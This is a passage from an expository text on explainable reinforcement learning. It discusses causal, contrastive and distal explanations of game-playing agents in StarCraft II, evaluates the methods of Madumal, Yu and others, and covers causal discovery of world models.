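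> Because building a depot leads to 10 marines and 5 destroyed enemy units, whereas building a barracks would lead to 9 marines and 4.5 destroyed units.

The template that Madumal and colleagues use would instead call the depot "more desirable" and leave out the numbers. This is easier to read but hides how close the two options are. They differ by half an enemy unit, so if the equation for $D$ is typically off by a whole unit, the model gives no real basis for preferring the depot.

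If the barracks also led to 10 marines, the comparison would no longer include marines or destroyed units. The only remaining difference would be that one action yields a depot and the other a barracks, which gives no reason to prefer either. A program should check for this case before filling in a template that includes the word "desirable".

Both answers also assume that the agent will go on to train and attack. The distal explanations in the next section name the later action.

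### Hard cases

An action may raise one reward and lower another. Suppose the small game also gives points for buildings that survive an enemy raid. Building a depot leads to 5 destroyed units and no surviving buildings, while building a barracks leads to 4.5 destroyed units and one surviving building. The barracks is better by 5.5 to 5 if each destroyed unit and surviving building counts for one point, but the depot is better by 15 to 14.5 if a destroyed unit counts for three. The explanation cannot include these weights, so it cannot show which difference decided the agent's choice.

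Another approach is to compare the rewards directly. As *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes, some researchers split the reward into components, one for each type of reward, with

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a)$$

and train the agent to keep a separate action value for each component. With three points for a destroyed unit, the depot gains 1.5 points on destroyed units and loses 1 point on surviving buildings. This shows the trade-off and which side won, though not how a depot leads to destroyed units. An explanation could include both, since each reward variable already marks the end of a causal chain.

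An answer can also become too long when there are many rewards. Yu and colleagues let the questioner choose which rewards to ask about. In their example of a spacecraft landing on the moon, they include only two of the many kinds of reward, one for getting closer to the target and one for reducing the tilt.

In the first version of their paper, Madumal and colleagues had the program choose among several explanations by picking the one with the largest total gap between current and optimal values. They reasoned that the most surprising fact best resolves the listener's confusion. But the rule adds up gaps in different units, so a gap of 40 health points would outrank a gap of three barracks. The published version omits this rule.

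In other cases, the two actions have the same first effect. Suppose the agent can build a depot at either the front or the back of its base, and the model counts only depots. The chains and their values are identical, so the comparison returns nothing. This is correct for the model, but the definitions don't specify what to tell the user. An accurate answer would be that the model contains no difference between the two actions. The real reason for the choice may be something the designer left out, such as the risk of an attack on the front. If one action instead built two depots, the chains would contain the same variables with different values, and the comparison would work as usual.

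Sometimes the foil was impossible. Miller's definition of a contrastive cause requires the foil to happen in some situation that the model allows. If there is no such situation, he argues, the answer should be that the foil is infeasible, without any comparison. In StarCraft II, for example, a player needs a depot before building a barracks. Suppose an agent with neither builds a depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The equations of the small game predict 3 marines with the depot and 2 with the barracks, so the program would answer that the depot leads to more marines. But the agent couldn't have built a barracks yet, and the equations don't include that rule. Many game environments list the legal actions at each step, so the program could check the foil against that list before simulating anything.

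An agent may also have chosen its action at random. During training, a Q-learning agent typically explores by sometimes trying a random action. If it builds a barracks this way, the program will still explain that this leads to more marines and more destroyed units. Each link in the chain may be true, but the agent built the barracks by chance. Turning off exploration after training solves this for Q-learning, but some other algorithms learn a probability for each action and normally choose actions by sampling from these probabilities. Three of the six benchmark agents that Madumal and colleagues tested, including the StarCraft II one, use algorithms of this kind. For such an agent, a fair answer would include the probability of the chosen action. If the agent had a 55% chance of building a depot and a 45% chance of building a barracks, it would be misleading to give a confident reason for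 the depot.

The model can predict a better outcome for the foil than for the action the agent took. Suppose the agent in the small game builds a barracks and someone asks why it didn't build a depot. The model predicts 4.5 destroyed units for the barracks and 5 for the depot. A fixed template would still describe the barracks as more desirable, which contradicts those predictions. The program should instead report that the model predicts a better outcome for the depot. The agent may have made a mistake, the equations may be wrong, or the barracks may have a benefit that the graph doesn't include.

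In the small game, this happens every time the agent builds a barracks. An extra depot always adds 3 marines and an extra barracks always adds 2, so the linear equation always favours the depot. It therefore cannot explain why a sensible agent would build some of each. Suppose instead that each depot supports 8 marines and each barracks produces 5, so that the smaller of the two totals sets the size of the army:

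$$N = \min(8S,\ 5B)$$

With one depot and two barracks, a second depot raises the army from 8 to 10 marines, while a third barracks leaves it at 8. Once the agent builds the second depot, a third depot would leave the army at 10, but a third barracks would raise it to 15. In the model, the better order is now a depot first and a barracks second. A linear equation may predict the army's size well on average and still not provide an answer to this kind of why-not question.

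*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* replaces the structural equations with a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, so it does not compare predicted outcomes. The tree has no more leaves than there are actions. To answer "why A?", the program collects the variables that the tree tests on its way to A, keeps those that are also on A's causal chain, and adds the reward variables. In one example, the tree tests the number of units and the number of barracks before it chooses to build a depot. The number of barracks is not on the depot's causal chain, so the answer mentions only the agent's four units and its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

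For "why not B?", the program looks for a small change to the state that would make the tree choose B. In the example, the tree chooses a depot when the agent has at most 5 units and more than 2 barracks, and the agent has 3 barracks. The program starts with the last test on the path and lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just past the threshold. The tree then chooses a barracks. The answer contrasts 3 with 1.99, meaning that the agent already had three barracks and would have built another if it had two or fewer.

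This answer could account for an agent that alternates between depots and barracks, even if every equation favoured depots. It also responds to the foil more directly than the answer about one depot and three. However, it only states when the tree switches actions, so the listener still has to work out why three barracks are enough. A later section covers how well such a tree matches the agent.

### How much to leave out

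The theoretical case for short answers is strong because a contrastive answer can leave out whatever the fact and the foil share. Miller adds that they usually share a lot, since people tend to ask about foils that are close to the fact. For example, people are more likely to ask "why a crow rather than a magpie?" than "why a crow rather than an emu?"

Evidence from users is less encouraging. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two ways of describing an agent's whole policy in a 20 × 20 maze. Participants saw a decision tree and predicted the agent's next move from a marked square. The complete tree gave a move for every square. The contrastive tree gave a move only where the agent differed from "Alice", a simple policy that participants had memorised: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other,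 and stay put if blocked. Everywhere else, it indicated that the agent did the same as Alice. Each policy had one tree of each type, and the policies were chosen to cover all four combinations of small trees (4 or 5 leaves) and large ones (9 or 10).

The complete trees generally worked better than the contrastive ones when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. Narayanan and colleagues mainly measured response time, because they had told participants to put accuracy first and accuracy was high. Participants don't seem to have forgotten the contrast, since 98% correctly answered a question about Alice's policy halfway through. The contrastive trees more likely did worse because they required the extra step of working out what Alice would do. The sample was also selective, because the researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people for failing the practice questions.

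This result does not transfer directly to action influence models. Someone who asks "why not a barracks?" has already chosen the foil, and the answer can include the numbers for both actions, so the person doesn't have to remember a second policy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a contrastive or shorter answer is easier to use.

A short answer can also omit the variable that matters. Yu and colleagues give two explanations for a decision to build supply depots in their marine game. In the complete one, supply depots immediately increase from 7 to 11 and money falls from 505 to 330. Barracks increase from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three. After four steps, marines have increased from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. The minimally complete explanation includes only the increase in marines and the reward.

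The short version is much easier to read, but it leaves out the barracks, which produce marines, and even the depots, which the definition by Madumal and colleagues would have kept as the head variable. Yu and colleagues interpret the full chain as showing that the agent builds depots to unlock barracks and to supply its marines. But unlocking barracks takes only one depot, and the agent already had seven, so that cannot have been a reason for building another. A listener could spot this problem only from the long version.

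Neither version shows that the new depots made any difference. Both list what happened after the agent built them, but the agent started with seven depots and no marines, so the marines might have appeared anyway. Comparing building depots with doing nothing could settle this. If the simulation without new depots also ended with six marines, the new depots would not explain the marines. A contrast can therefore improve an answer even when it makes the answer longer.

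Madumal and colleagues shorten both chains before comparing them, so a difference in a dropped variable can never appear in the answer. It would be safer to compare the complete chains first and then decide what to drop. To test whether a variable matters, the program could set it to its value under the foil, rerun the rest of the simulation, and check whether the advantage in reward disappears. In the small game, setting the number of marines to 9 after the agent builds a depot reduces the number of destroyed units to 4.5, so marines account for the entire advantage.

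When an action reaches the reward along several branches, this test can show which branch matters. On a single unbranched chain, it cannot choose between the variables, since resetting any one of them removes the whole advantage. Which variables to leave out of the explanation then depends on what the listener knows. A StarCraft II player can work out that depots lead to marines by way of barracks, while a newcomer needs to be told. Madumal and colleagues assume a listener with no prior knowledge of the causal model, who is least able to fill in missing steps. Even the study they cite for putting goals first is subtitled "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", and a barracks is a precondition for marines.

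## Distal explanations: actions that make later actions possible

Building a supply depot doesn't destroy anything directly, and it helps the agent only if the agent later trains marines and attacks with them. The listener had to infer this from the answers in the previous section. A distal explanation includes the later action, for example by saying that the agent builds a depot so that it can train more marines.

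### Causing and enabling

In 2005, the psychologists Denis Hilton, John McClure and Ben Slugoski divided causal chains into five types. Miller illustrates two of them with a light switch. In an *unfolding chain*, each event brings about the next. Flipping the switch sends a current to the lamp, and the current turns the lamp on. In an *opportunity chain*, A enables B and B causes C. Installing a switch enables someone to flip it, though this may not happen for years, and flipping it turns the lamp on.

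According to Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling (2009), in *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent*, "A enables B" means that A affects B, that B requires something like A, and that B has another cause as well. Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, summarise this as an equation in which B happens only if both A and a further condition X hold:

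$$B = A \wedge X$$

In the depot example, A is the room that the depot provides for extra marines, B is the training of those marines, and X is the agent's decision to train them. *Causal reasoning with mental models* reports that people find "enables" more confusing than "causes" when they list which combinations of events a causal statement allows, though they still give the expected combinations more often than chance.

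When people choose one link in a causal chain as the explanation, their choice depends greatly on whether any of the links is a human action. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tend to choose the most recent cause in a chain of physical events, but trace the outcome back to an earlier cause if that cause is a human action. Their choices were more closely related to whether a cause seemed sufficient for the outcome than to how the two varied together. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, found that people also preferred voluntary actions to physical causes in chains with bad outcomes, such as a forest fire, apparently because they thought society could do more to control voluntary actions.

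The most relevant evidence on opportunity chains comes from *Acting knowingly* (Hilton, McClure and Moir, 2016). In its four experiments, a physical event created an opportunity, and then either a person's action or another physical event produced the outcome. When the person knew about the opportunity, the outcome looked deliberate and people judged the action to be more of a cause.

This gives some support for mentioning the later action, but it applies only loosely to a game-playing agent. Participants judged what caused an outcome, whereas someone who asks "why a depot?" wants the reason for the first step. The agent also creates its own opportunity instead of finding one created by a physical event. The finding about knowledge is also a reason to word explanations carefully, because "It built a depot to enable training" suggests that the agent had the training in mind, which is a stronger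 claim than that the training came later.

Psychologists use *distal* for the opposite end of the chain. Looking back from the lamp, they call installing the switch the distal cause and flipping it the proximal one. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* looks forward from the agent's present action, installing the switch, so the distal action is the flip. Evidence that people cite distal causes therefore doesn't show that they cite distal actions in this sense. For example, Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, found that people explain actions by indirect causes as well as direct ones. Someone might say that Matthew carried an old lady's bag because he felt sorry for her, but he felt sorry before he picked up the bag.

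### What people wrote about StarCraft agents

For *Distal Explanations*, Madumal and colleagues collected 240 explanations of agents' behaviour from 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants first watched agents play StarCraft II. A third saw only the video, a third also got explanations that listed relevant state variables, and a third got causal explanations from an action influence model. They then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action, and wrote their own explanation in a text box. Each person did this eight times. The researchers excluded six people for writing gibberish, giving answers of one or two words, or responding suspiciously fast.

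The researchers then used *thematic analysis*, splitting the explanations into small chunks and tagging each chunk by hand with the concept it expressed. They went through the whole set again to look for concepts they had missed. The ten tags, or codes, were action, feature, temporal, objective, causality, quantitative, qualitative, uncertainty, contrastive and goal. An explanation could get several codes.

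Actions and features were the most common codes, followed by "temporal", which the researchers interpret as references to actions the agent will take later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers", which is a clear opportunity chain. Groups that had not seen causal explanations also used causal language, so participants weren't simply copying it.

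The temporal code ranks only third, although the paper's introduction says the explanations "predominantly" refer to a future action. The code also covers any reference to time, and its example includes training marines "right away", which is partly about speed. The number of temporal codes is therefore not a measure of how many explanations describe opportunity chains.

The task may have encouraged people to write about the future, since they had just predicted the agent's next action. One participant wrote that the army was in good health and would most likely continue to attack, which sounds more like a defence of a prediction than an explanation of something the agent had done. A better test would have people explain an action they had already seen, without making a prediction first, and count only answers in which one action makes another possible.

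The researchers also checked eleven earlier methods against their list of codes and marked none of them as covering "temporal". This may be too strict, because they describe one of the eleven, by Yosuke Fukuchi and colleagues, as generating explanations of an agent's future behaviour. Still, the action influence model clearly lacked something that at least some people include when explaining an agent's behaviour.

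### A decision tree in place of the agent

The distal method combines an action influence graph with two models trained on the agent's behaviour. One is the decision tree from the previous section, which serves as a *surrogate policy* for the agent. The other is a neural network that predicts a later action.

The program saves a pair $(s_t, a_t)$ at each step of the agent's training and trains the tree to predict the action $a_t$ from the state $s_t$. This training doesn't use the reward or the next state, so the tree learns which action the agent takes, while the structural equations model the effects of actions. The tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the structural equations did on all six benchmarks. If the agent's policy is a decision tree, the program can use that instead.

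In the smaller game, the tree might learn these rules:

1. If there are at least 10 marines, attack.
2. Otherwise, if there are fewer than 2 depots, build a depot.
3. Otherwise, if there are fewer than 2 barracks, build a barracks.
4. Otherwise, train.

The agent has one depot, two barracks and seven marines, so it builds a depot. The *decision path* for this choice contains the two tests that led to it, one on the number of marines and one on the number of depots. Both variables are on the causal chain from depots to marines to destroyed units, so the program keeps both.

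Suppose someone asks why the agent didn't train. The last test on the path through the tree is the number of depots, so the program raises that number from 1 to just over 2. The agent already has two barracks, so the tree's output changes to training. The program can then explain that the agent has one depot and would have trained with two.

"Why not a barracks?" is harder to answer. Raising the number of depots makes the tree choose training, and raising the number of marines to 10 makes it choose attacking. The tree would choose a barracks only if the agent had at least two depots and fewer than two barracks. The search never changes the number of barracks, because the path to "build a depot" has no test on that number. It would be more reliable to start from the leaf for the foil and list the tests on its path that the current state fails.

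Starting with the test closest to the leaf also doesn't guarantee the smallest change in the game. Changing the result of the last test might take four more depots, while changing the first takes only one more marine. If both changes lead to the foil, most people would probably consider the extra marine the closer alternative.

The researchers expect a tree with as many leaves as actions to have one leaf for each action, but this isn't guaranteed. If an agent rarely builds barracks, a tree with four leaves might use two for different situations in which the agent trains units and none for building barracks. Then no change to the state can lead to a barracks, so the program can't answer a why-not question about one.

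### Predicting the later action

The second learned model is a *recurrent neural network*, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. It takes a series of states and actions and produces a single prediction at the end:

$$\hat{y}_{N+1} = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N), \qquad x_t = (s_t, a_t)$$

The prediction $\hat{y}_{N+1}$ consists of the distal action and its expected cumulative reward. The network has one hidden layer of 10 units and trains on batches of 100 examples from the agent's saved experience. The researchers note that other sequence models would also work.

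The training data consists of sequences from the agent's experience that each end with the last action of a causal chain, which in StarCraft II is always an attack. The target is the next action on the chain. It is not quite clear how these two rules fit together, since a sequence that already includes the attack leaves nothing on the chain to predict. To explain why the agent builds a depot, it makes sense to end the input when the agent builds it and use the next action on the depot's chain as the target. If the agent builds a depot, builds a barracks, trains and then attacks, the target would then be "train", because building a barracks is not on the depot's chain.

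When someone asks a question, the program runs the network on the agent's recent steps. It includes the predicted action in the answer only if that action labels an arrow on the present action's causal chain. The sentence template then has slots for:

- a variable from the decision tree, with its current value and the value that would change the decision
- the present action
- the distal action
- the reward variables

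In the paper's example, the agent trains a marine and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The older causal method produces the explanation that training a marine gives the agent more units, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The distal explanation has the same goal, but its reason is that the number of units is below the "optimal number 18", so training a marine to enable an attack is more desirable.

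The number 18 is puzzling, because the researchers give the actual number of units as 10 and the counterfactual number as 5. "Optimal" is also the wrong word for a threshold in the tree. The threshold marks where the imitated agent switches actions, and the agent may switch too early or too late. "It would have built a barracks if it had five units" would be more accurate and easier to check.

### A depot that permits training

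In the smaller game, the agent already has the 7 marines that one depot and two barracks can support, so training now would add no more. If it builds a second depot first, it can train 3 more before it attacks. Under the tree's rules, the agent builds a depot, then trains marines, then attacks.

With "train" as the predicted distal action, the answer to "why a depot?" becomes:

> The agent builds a supply depot because it has fewer than two, so that it can train more marines and destroy more enemy units.

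This is more useful than the earlier answer because it fills in the step between having room for more marines and having more marines, which a newcomer to StarCraft might not know. It also contains a prediction, so anyone watching can see that the explanation was wrong if the agent builds the depot and then never trains any marines. A human teammate could use the prediction to plan ahead, and in a study with 90 participants, distal explanations had their clearest advantage in a collaborative task.

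For a simple chain, a program could read the next action from the graph without the network, since the arrow from depots to marines is already labeled "train". The network becomes useful when the chain branches. If depots also made room for tanks, the graph would contain both "train marines" and "train tanks", and the network could pick the one that this agent is more likely to do next.

But the program can't name an enabled action if the designer left the relevant arrow out of the graph. Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft II graph has no arrow from depots to barracks. If an agent builds its first depot to unlock a barracks, the network may correctly predict "build a barracks", but the program will discard the prediction because that action isn't on the depot's chain. People do give this kind of reason, as one of the 30 participants mentioned that the agent should build its depots before a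 barracks.

### Following and enabling

The researchers define the distal action as the one that depends most on the present action, but they train the network to predict the next action on the chain, which they describe as an approximation. A program with a model of the environment could look up which actions have to come before others, but a model-free agent doesn't have one.

The approximation can fail even when the graph is correct. Suppose the agent has two depots and two barracks in the version of the small game where $N = \min(8S,\ 5B)$. The depots have room for 16 marines, but the barracks can produce only 10, so the limit is 10. A battle has just reduced the army to 4. The agent builds a third depot, as it always does after a battle, and then trains 6 marines.

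This order appears many times in the network's data, so the network predicts "train" after the depot. Training is on the depot's causal chain, so the prediction passes the check, and the program's explanation is that the agent built the depot to enable training. This is false, because the agent could have trained the same 6 marines without the third depot. The depot and the training occur together because the agent does both after a battle.

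More recordings of the same agent wouldn't solve the problem. If the agent always builds a depot before it trains, the data contain no cases of training without a new depot. Random exploration early in learning might supply a few, but the network still has to predict the next action, and "train" remains the best prediction.

To test for enablement, one needs to compare what B achieves with and without A, starting from the same state $s$. In a simulator that can return to a saved state, a tester would first run A and then B. The tester would then go back, replace A with waiting, and run B again. If $g_B$ is what B achieves, such as the number of new marines, the difference is

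$$E(A \to B \mid s) = g_B(s \text{ after } A) - g_B(s \text{ after waiting})$$

For the third depot, this gives $6 - 6 = 0$, so the depot did not enable the training. Suppose instead that the agent has one depot, two barracks and a full army of 8. A second depot raises the limit to 10, so the difference is $2 - 0 = 2$, and the depot does enable training. For a strict requirement, such as needing a depot before a barracks, $g_B$ can be 1 if the game allows the action and 0 if it doesn't.

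The tester has to force B in both runs. If the agent chose its own actions, it might train after building the depot and do something else after waiting, simply because it had learned to act that way, and the tester would mistake that difference for enablement. Replacing A with waiting also affects the result, because another action might make B possible too. A fair explanation wouldn't then imply that A was the only way to enable B.

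Without a simulator, a program could run the same comparison on the fitted structural equations, but the result would depend on the form of the equations. The linear equation $N = 3S + 2B$ adds 3 marines for every depot, so the comparison would wrongly show that the third depot lets the agent train 3 more marines.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that predicts the sequence of outcomes the agent can expect after an action, so it does not have to choose a single later action. It can also make these predictions for actions the agent would not choose, which lets people compare the alternatives. For the third depot, it might predict an army of 10 marines a few steps later, whether the agent builds the depot or waits. A listener could see from this that the depot made no difference to the army. However, the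 predictions assume that the agent keeps following its policy after the first action, so they may not separate what an action makes possible from what the agent usually does next.

### Acting for the sake of a later action

One action can enable another even if the agent didn't take the first for that reason. If a key lies on the shortest path to the exit, an agent will pick it up as it passes. The key may let the agent open a door, but the agent would have taken the same path even if there had been no door.

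Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for this. They block the later action, let the agent plan again, and check whether it still takes the earlier one. Their *strategic link score* is the drop in the probability of the earlier action $a$ in state $s$ when the later action $\tilde{a}$ is no longer available in state $\tilde{s}$:

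$$\mathfrak{S}_{(s,a) \to (\tilde{s},\tilde{a})} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi^{\text{blocked}}(a \mid s)$$

One test used a maze where every step costs the agent one point. The direct route is long, but a key slightly off the route opens a door to a shortcut. When the door was blocked, the agent no longer went to get the key. Blocking an unrelated move had no such effect. The scores linked the agent's first two moves, towards the key, to its ninth, through the door. In another maze with two keys for two separate shortcuts, the scores linked each key only to its own door. When a single shortcut needed both keys, the scores also linked the keys to each other, since one is useless without the other.

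A smaller example shows why watching the agent isn't enough. An agent makes two choices. In the first state, it can stay or move on to a second state, where it can take a smaller or a larger prize. These are the total rewards under two different reward functions:

| Plan | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Move on, take the larger prize | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
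| Move on, take the smaller prize | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Stay both times | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The best plan is the same under both reward functions, and moving on enables the agent to take the larger prize. If the larger prize were unavailable, the first reward function would make it better to stay, so the score is 1, while the second would still make it better to move on, so the score is 0. (The policies depend only on the current state, so the agent can't stay once and then move on.) Only the first agent moves on for the sake of the larger prize. A recurrent network trained on either agent's behaviour would get the same data, so it would make the same predictions.

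Replanning is the main difficulty for model-free agents. A trained StarCraft agent has a fixed policy, so it might keep building depots even if a tester blocked it from training units. To get a meaningful score, the tester would have to retrain the agent with that action blocked, and repeat this for each later action of interest. Retraining takes little compute in a small maze but a lot in StarCraft II.

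Hüyük and Doshi-Velez do not need to retrain agents that adapt on their own. In a traffic simulation, they closed a main road after the last of ten junctions and watched where drivers switched to the highway. The share of drivers who stayed on the main road at the ninth junction fell by 25 percentage points. Under the best routing policy, drivers would have switched at the first junction, so the simulated drivers did not plan very far ahead.

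Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the score can also miss a purpose when there are several ways to achieve it. If the agent builds a depot so that it can train either marines or tanks, it still has a reason to build the depot when only one of them is blocked. The scores for marines and tanks could therefore both be zero. The tester would have to block both at once to find the link.

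## Learning the causal graph from interaction data

The StarCraft II graph that Madumal and colleagues drew by hand has no arrow from depots to barracks. Yu and colleagues instead used *causal discovery*, which means inferring a causal graph from data, to learn the arrows from recorded play. Their model of the marine game includes the dependence of barracks on depots.

### Time order and independence tests

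Many methods for causal discovery rely on *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once we know certain other variables, learning one of the two doesn't help predict the other. Suppose depots affect marines and marines affect destroyed units, as in the small game. The number of depots then helps predict the number of destroyed units, but only until we know the number of marines. A program can conclude from this that no direct arrow links depots and destroyed units.

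The independence tests don't yet determine which way the remaining arrows run. They would give the same results if destroyed units affected marines and marines affected depots, or if marines affected both destroyed units and depots. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that many different graphs can imply the same independences, which is a basic limit of this approach.

Recorded transitions remove this ambiguity, because each one contains the state before and after an action. An effect can't come before its cause, so if nothing has an effect within a single step, every arrow must run from a current variable or the action to a next-step variable. The program only has to decide which of these arrows exist. Yu and colleagues use one test for each:

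$$u_i \to v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid \mathbf{u}_{-i}$$

Here $u_i$ is a current state variable or an action variable, $v_j$ is a next-step variable, and $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ contains all the other current variables and actions. The symbol $\not\perp$ means "not independent of". The marine game has six state variables and one action variable, so the program needs $7 \times 6 = 42$ tests.

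A designer can use the same test to check a hand-drawn arrow. The test holds everything else fixed because variables such as workers and marines can rise together without affecting each other. Such correlations appear even when the agent acts at random, since one past event can affect several current variables.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, prove a similar one-test rule and carry out the test with neural networks. They compare how well a network predicts the next value of variable $j$ with and without variable $i$ as an input:

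$$\text{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

This quantity, the *conditional mutual information*, is zero if variable $i$ adds no information. The program draws an arrow if the estimate exceeds a small threshold. Training a separate network for every pair would be slow, so Wang and colleagues train one network for each next-step variable and mask its inputs one at a time.

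### What the tests assume

The program needs data on every variable that affects two or more of the others. Suppose the designer leaves money out of the marine game. A rich player has already built many depots and will soon build many barracks, so the number of depots would help to predict how many barracks come next. The program would therefore draw an arrow from depots to barracks even if depots didn't unlock barracks. Some algorithms, such as FCI (Fast Causal Inference), allow for hidden common causes, but they may be unable to determine the direction of some arrows.

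Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own exploration has some protection from confounding, because no variable hidden from it influences both its exploratory actions and its rewards. An agent that learns from recordings of someone else lacks this protection. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* similarly treats running a policy in the environment as an intervention.

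This protection can disappear when the explanatory model has fewer variables than the agent's network. Suppose the network receives the strength of the enemy army and the agent attacks only when the enemy is weak. If the explanatory model omits enemy strength, it will overestimate how destructive an attack would be against a stronger enemy. An answer to "why didn't it attack?" would then rely on that overestimate.

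The rule also assumes that next-step variables don't affect one another within a step. This assumption fails if a step is long enough for the agent to finish a depot and then start a barracks. Wang and colleagues add that the assumption rules out redundant variables, such as a robot arm's joint angles recorded alongside the position of its hand.

The final assumption, *faithfulness*, is that every real dependence shows up in the data. It fails if two effects cancel exactly. For example, a depot might make room for three marines but use up the money for three others. Yu and colleagues consider such coincidences extremely rare, but an agent with fixed habits can produce them routinely, as the small game will show.

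### A causal world model

Yu and colleagues divide the environment into state, action, outcome and reward variables. Outcomes are events in a single step that matter for the reward. In a simulated moon landing, they include the fuel used, whether the lander crashed and whether it came to rest. If the user doesn't know the formula for part of the reward, the model can treat that part as an outcome and learn to predict it.

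Once the program has found the arrows, it trains a neural network for each next-step variable and outcome, using only the inputs with arrows into it. The network works in four steps:

1. It turns each input into a vector of the same length.
2. It computes a *contribution* $\mathbf{c}_i$ from each state variable and a contribution $\mathbf{c}_a$ from the action.
3. It computes a weight for each contribution and adds up the weighted contributions.
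4. It turns the sum into a prediction, such as a mean and a variance.

The weights come from *attention*, a method that neural networks use to weight their inputs. Each state variable has a trained vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, called its key, and the action determines another vector $\mathbf{q}^j$, called the query. The weights for next-step variable $j$ are

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{k}_i^{\top} \mathbf{q}^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(\mathbf{k}_{i'}^{\top} \mathbf{q}^j)}, \qquad \alpha_a^j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(\mathbf{k}_{i'}^{\top} \mathbf{q}^j)}$$

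They are positive and add up to 1. The keys are the same in every state, so the weights change only with the action. This lets the program turn a single graph into an action influence model. For any given action, it keeps the arrows whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and drops the rest. In the small game, the weights for the next number of marines might look like this:

| Action | Depots | Barracks | Current marines | Action itself |
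|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Build a depot | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the graph has arrows from depots and barracks to the number of marines when the agent trains marines. When the agent builds a depot, the number of marines doesn't change, and the only arrow into it comes from its current value.

Sharing one network across all actions avoids wasting data, as separate graphs do, and also allows continuous actions. The lander's two throttles can each take any value between −1 and 1, and the network can compute weights for any pair of settings.

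The drawback is that an arrow's weight can't depend on the state. In the version of the small game where $N = \min(8S,\ 5B)$, one depot and five barracks support 8 marines, and only another depot would raise that number. With five depots and one barracks, only another barracks would raise it. The network can still learn to predict both cases, but the weights for "train" are the same in each, so they can't show which building limits the number of marines. A weight also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because a small weight may multiply a large contribution.

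### From the model to a causal chain

To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps, as it does for why-not questions. It makes a copy of the graph for each step, with the arrows that apply under that step's action. For the first step, it includes only arrows into variables that the action can influence. It then searches for every path from the current state to the rewards the user has chosen.

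In the lander example, Yu and colleagues recorded 150,000 steps from a trained agent, with some noise added to its actions. In the explanation, which covers four steps, the throttles change the lander's speed and rotation. These change its position and angle, which bring rewards for approaching the target and staying upright. These causal links match the physics, and nobody had to specify them by hand.

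The program found no arrows into "came to rest", so no explanation could include it. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that resting wasn't an important consideration for the agent. They also give a safer reading, that the agent's behaviour gave the program too few chances to learn what causes the lander to rest. The environment rewards resting, so it could still have shaped the agent's training.

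### How accurate are the arrows?

To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state variables and four actions, where they knew the true arrows. They included misleading correlations, such as two variables that both grow over time without affecting each other. They compared three methods:

| Method | Arrows recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| Separate causal discovery for each action | 97.0% |
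| Attention with every possible arrow | 90.0% |
| Causal discovery, then attention | 99.3% |

The gap between 90.0% and 99.3% accuracy is bigger than it looks. Five current variables, five next-step variables and four actions give 100 possible arrows, but the equations contain only 26. If accuracy is the share of these 100 that a method classifies correctly, a graph with no arrows would score 74%. The result is good evidence that attention alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence about StarCraft II, since the test environment has no hidden variables and its equations are simple.

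Attention alone also gave the false link from game time to supply depots in the marine game a weight of about 0.78. Other models that skip causal discovery could produce similar false links. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that learns a policy and a next-state predictor together, then rates each variable by how sensitive the prediction is to it. Its ratings varied 82% less than random ones, but random ratings are a very weak baseline for judging an explanation.

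Robotics tasks are harder than the artificial environment. Wang and colleagues simulated a robot arm with movable and fixed objects on a table, which gave $23 \times 24 = 552$ possible arrows. Their method classified 90.2% of them correctly, compared with 84.4% for an earlier method that penalises the number of inputs. It still got about 54 arrows wrong, and a single wrong arrow can put a false reason into a causal chain.

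### Training an agent on the model

Yu and colleagues also used their model to train agents. The program alternates between collecting real experience, updating the graph and equations, and training the policy on short simulated runs. It uses five copies of the model to reduce the effect of any one copy's errors.

The agents did about as well as agents trained with dense models, which use every input, so requiring a sparse graph had little effect on performance in these four small environments. Compared with agents trained without a model, they learned faster in a pole-balancing task and in the lander with discrete actions, and they reached higher rewards in the marine game. In the lander with continuous throttles, final rewards were similar but training was more stable.

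Using the same model to train the agent and explain its behavior makes an explanation more likely to reflect what the agent learned from. If the model wrongly predicts that depots produce marines, the agent may build depots for that reason, and the explanation will contain the same mistake. The link is indirect, though, because the policy is a separate neural network. This benefit also doesn't apply to the lander explanation, which came from a model fitted after the agent's training.

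### How strict should the tests be?

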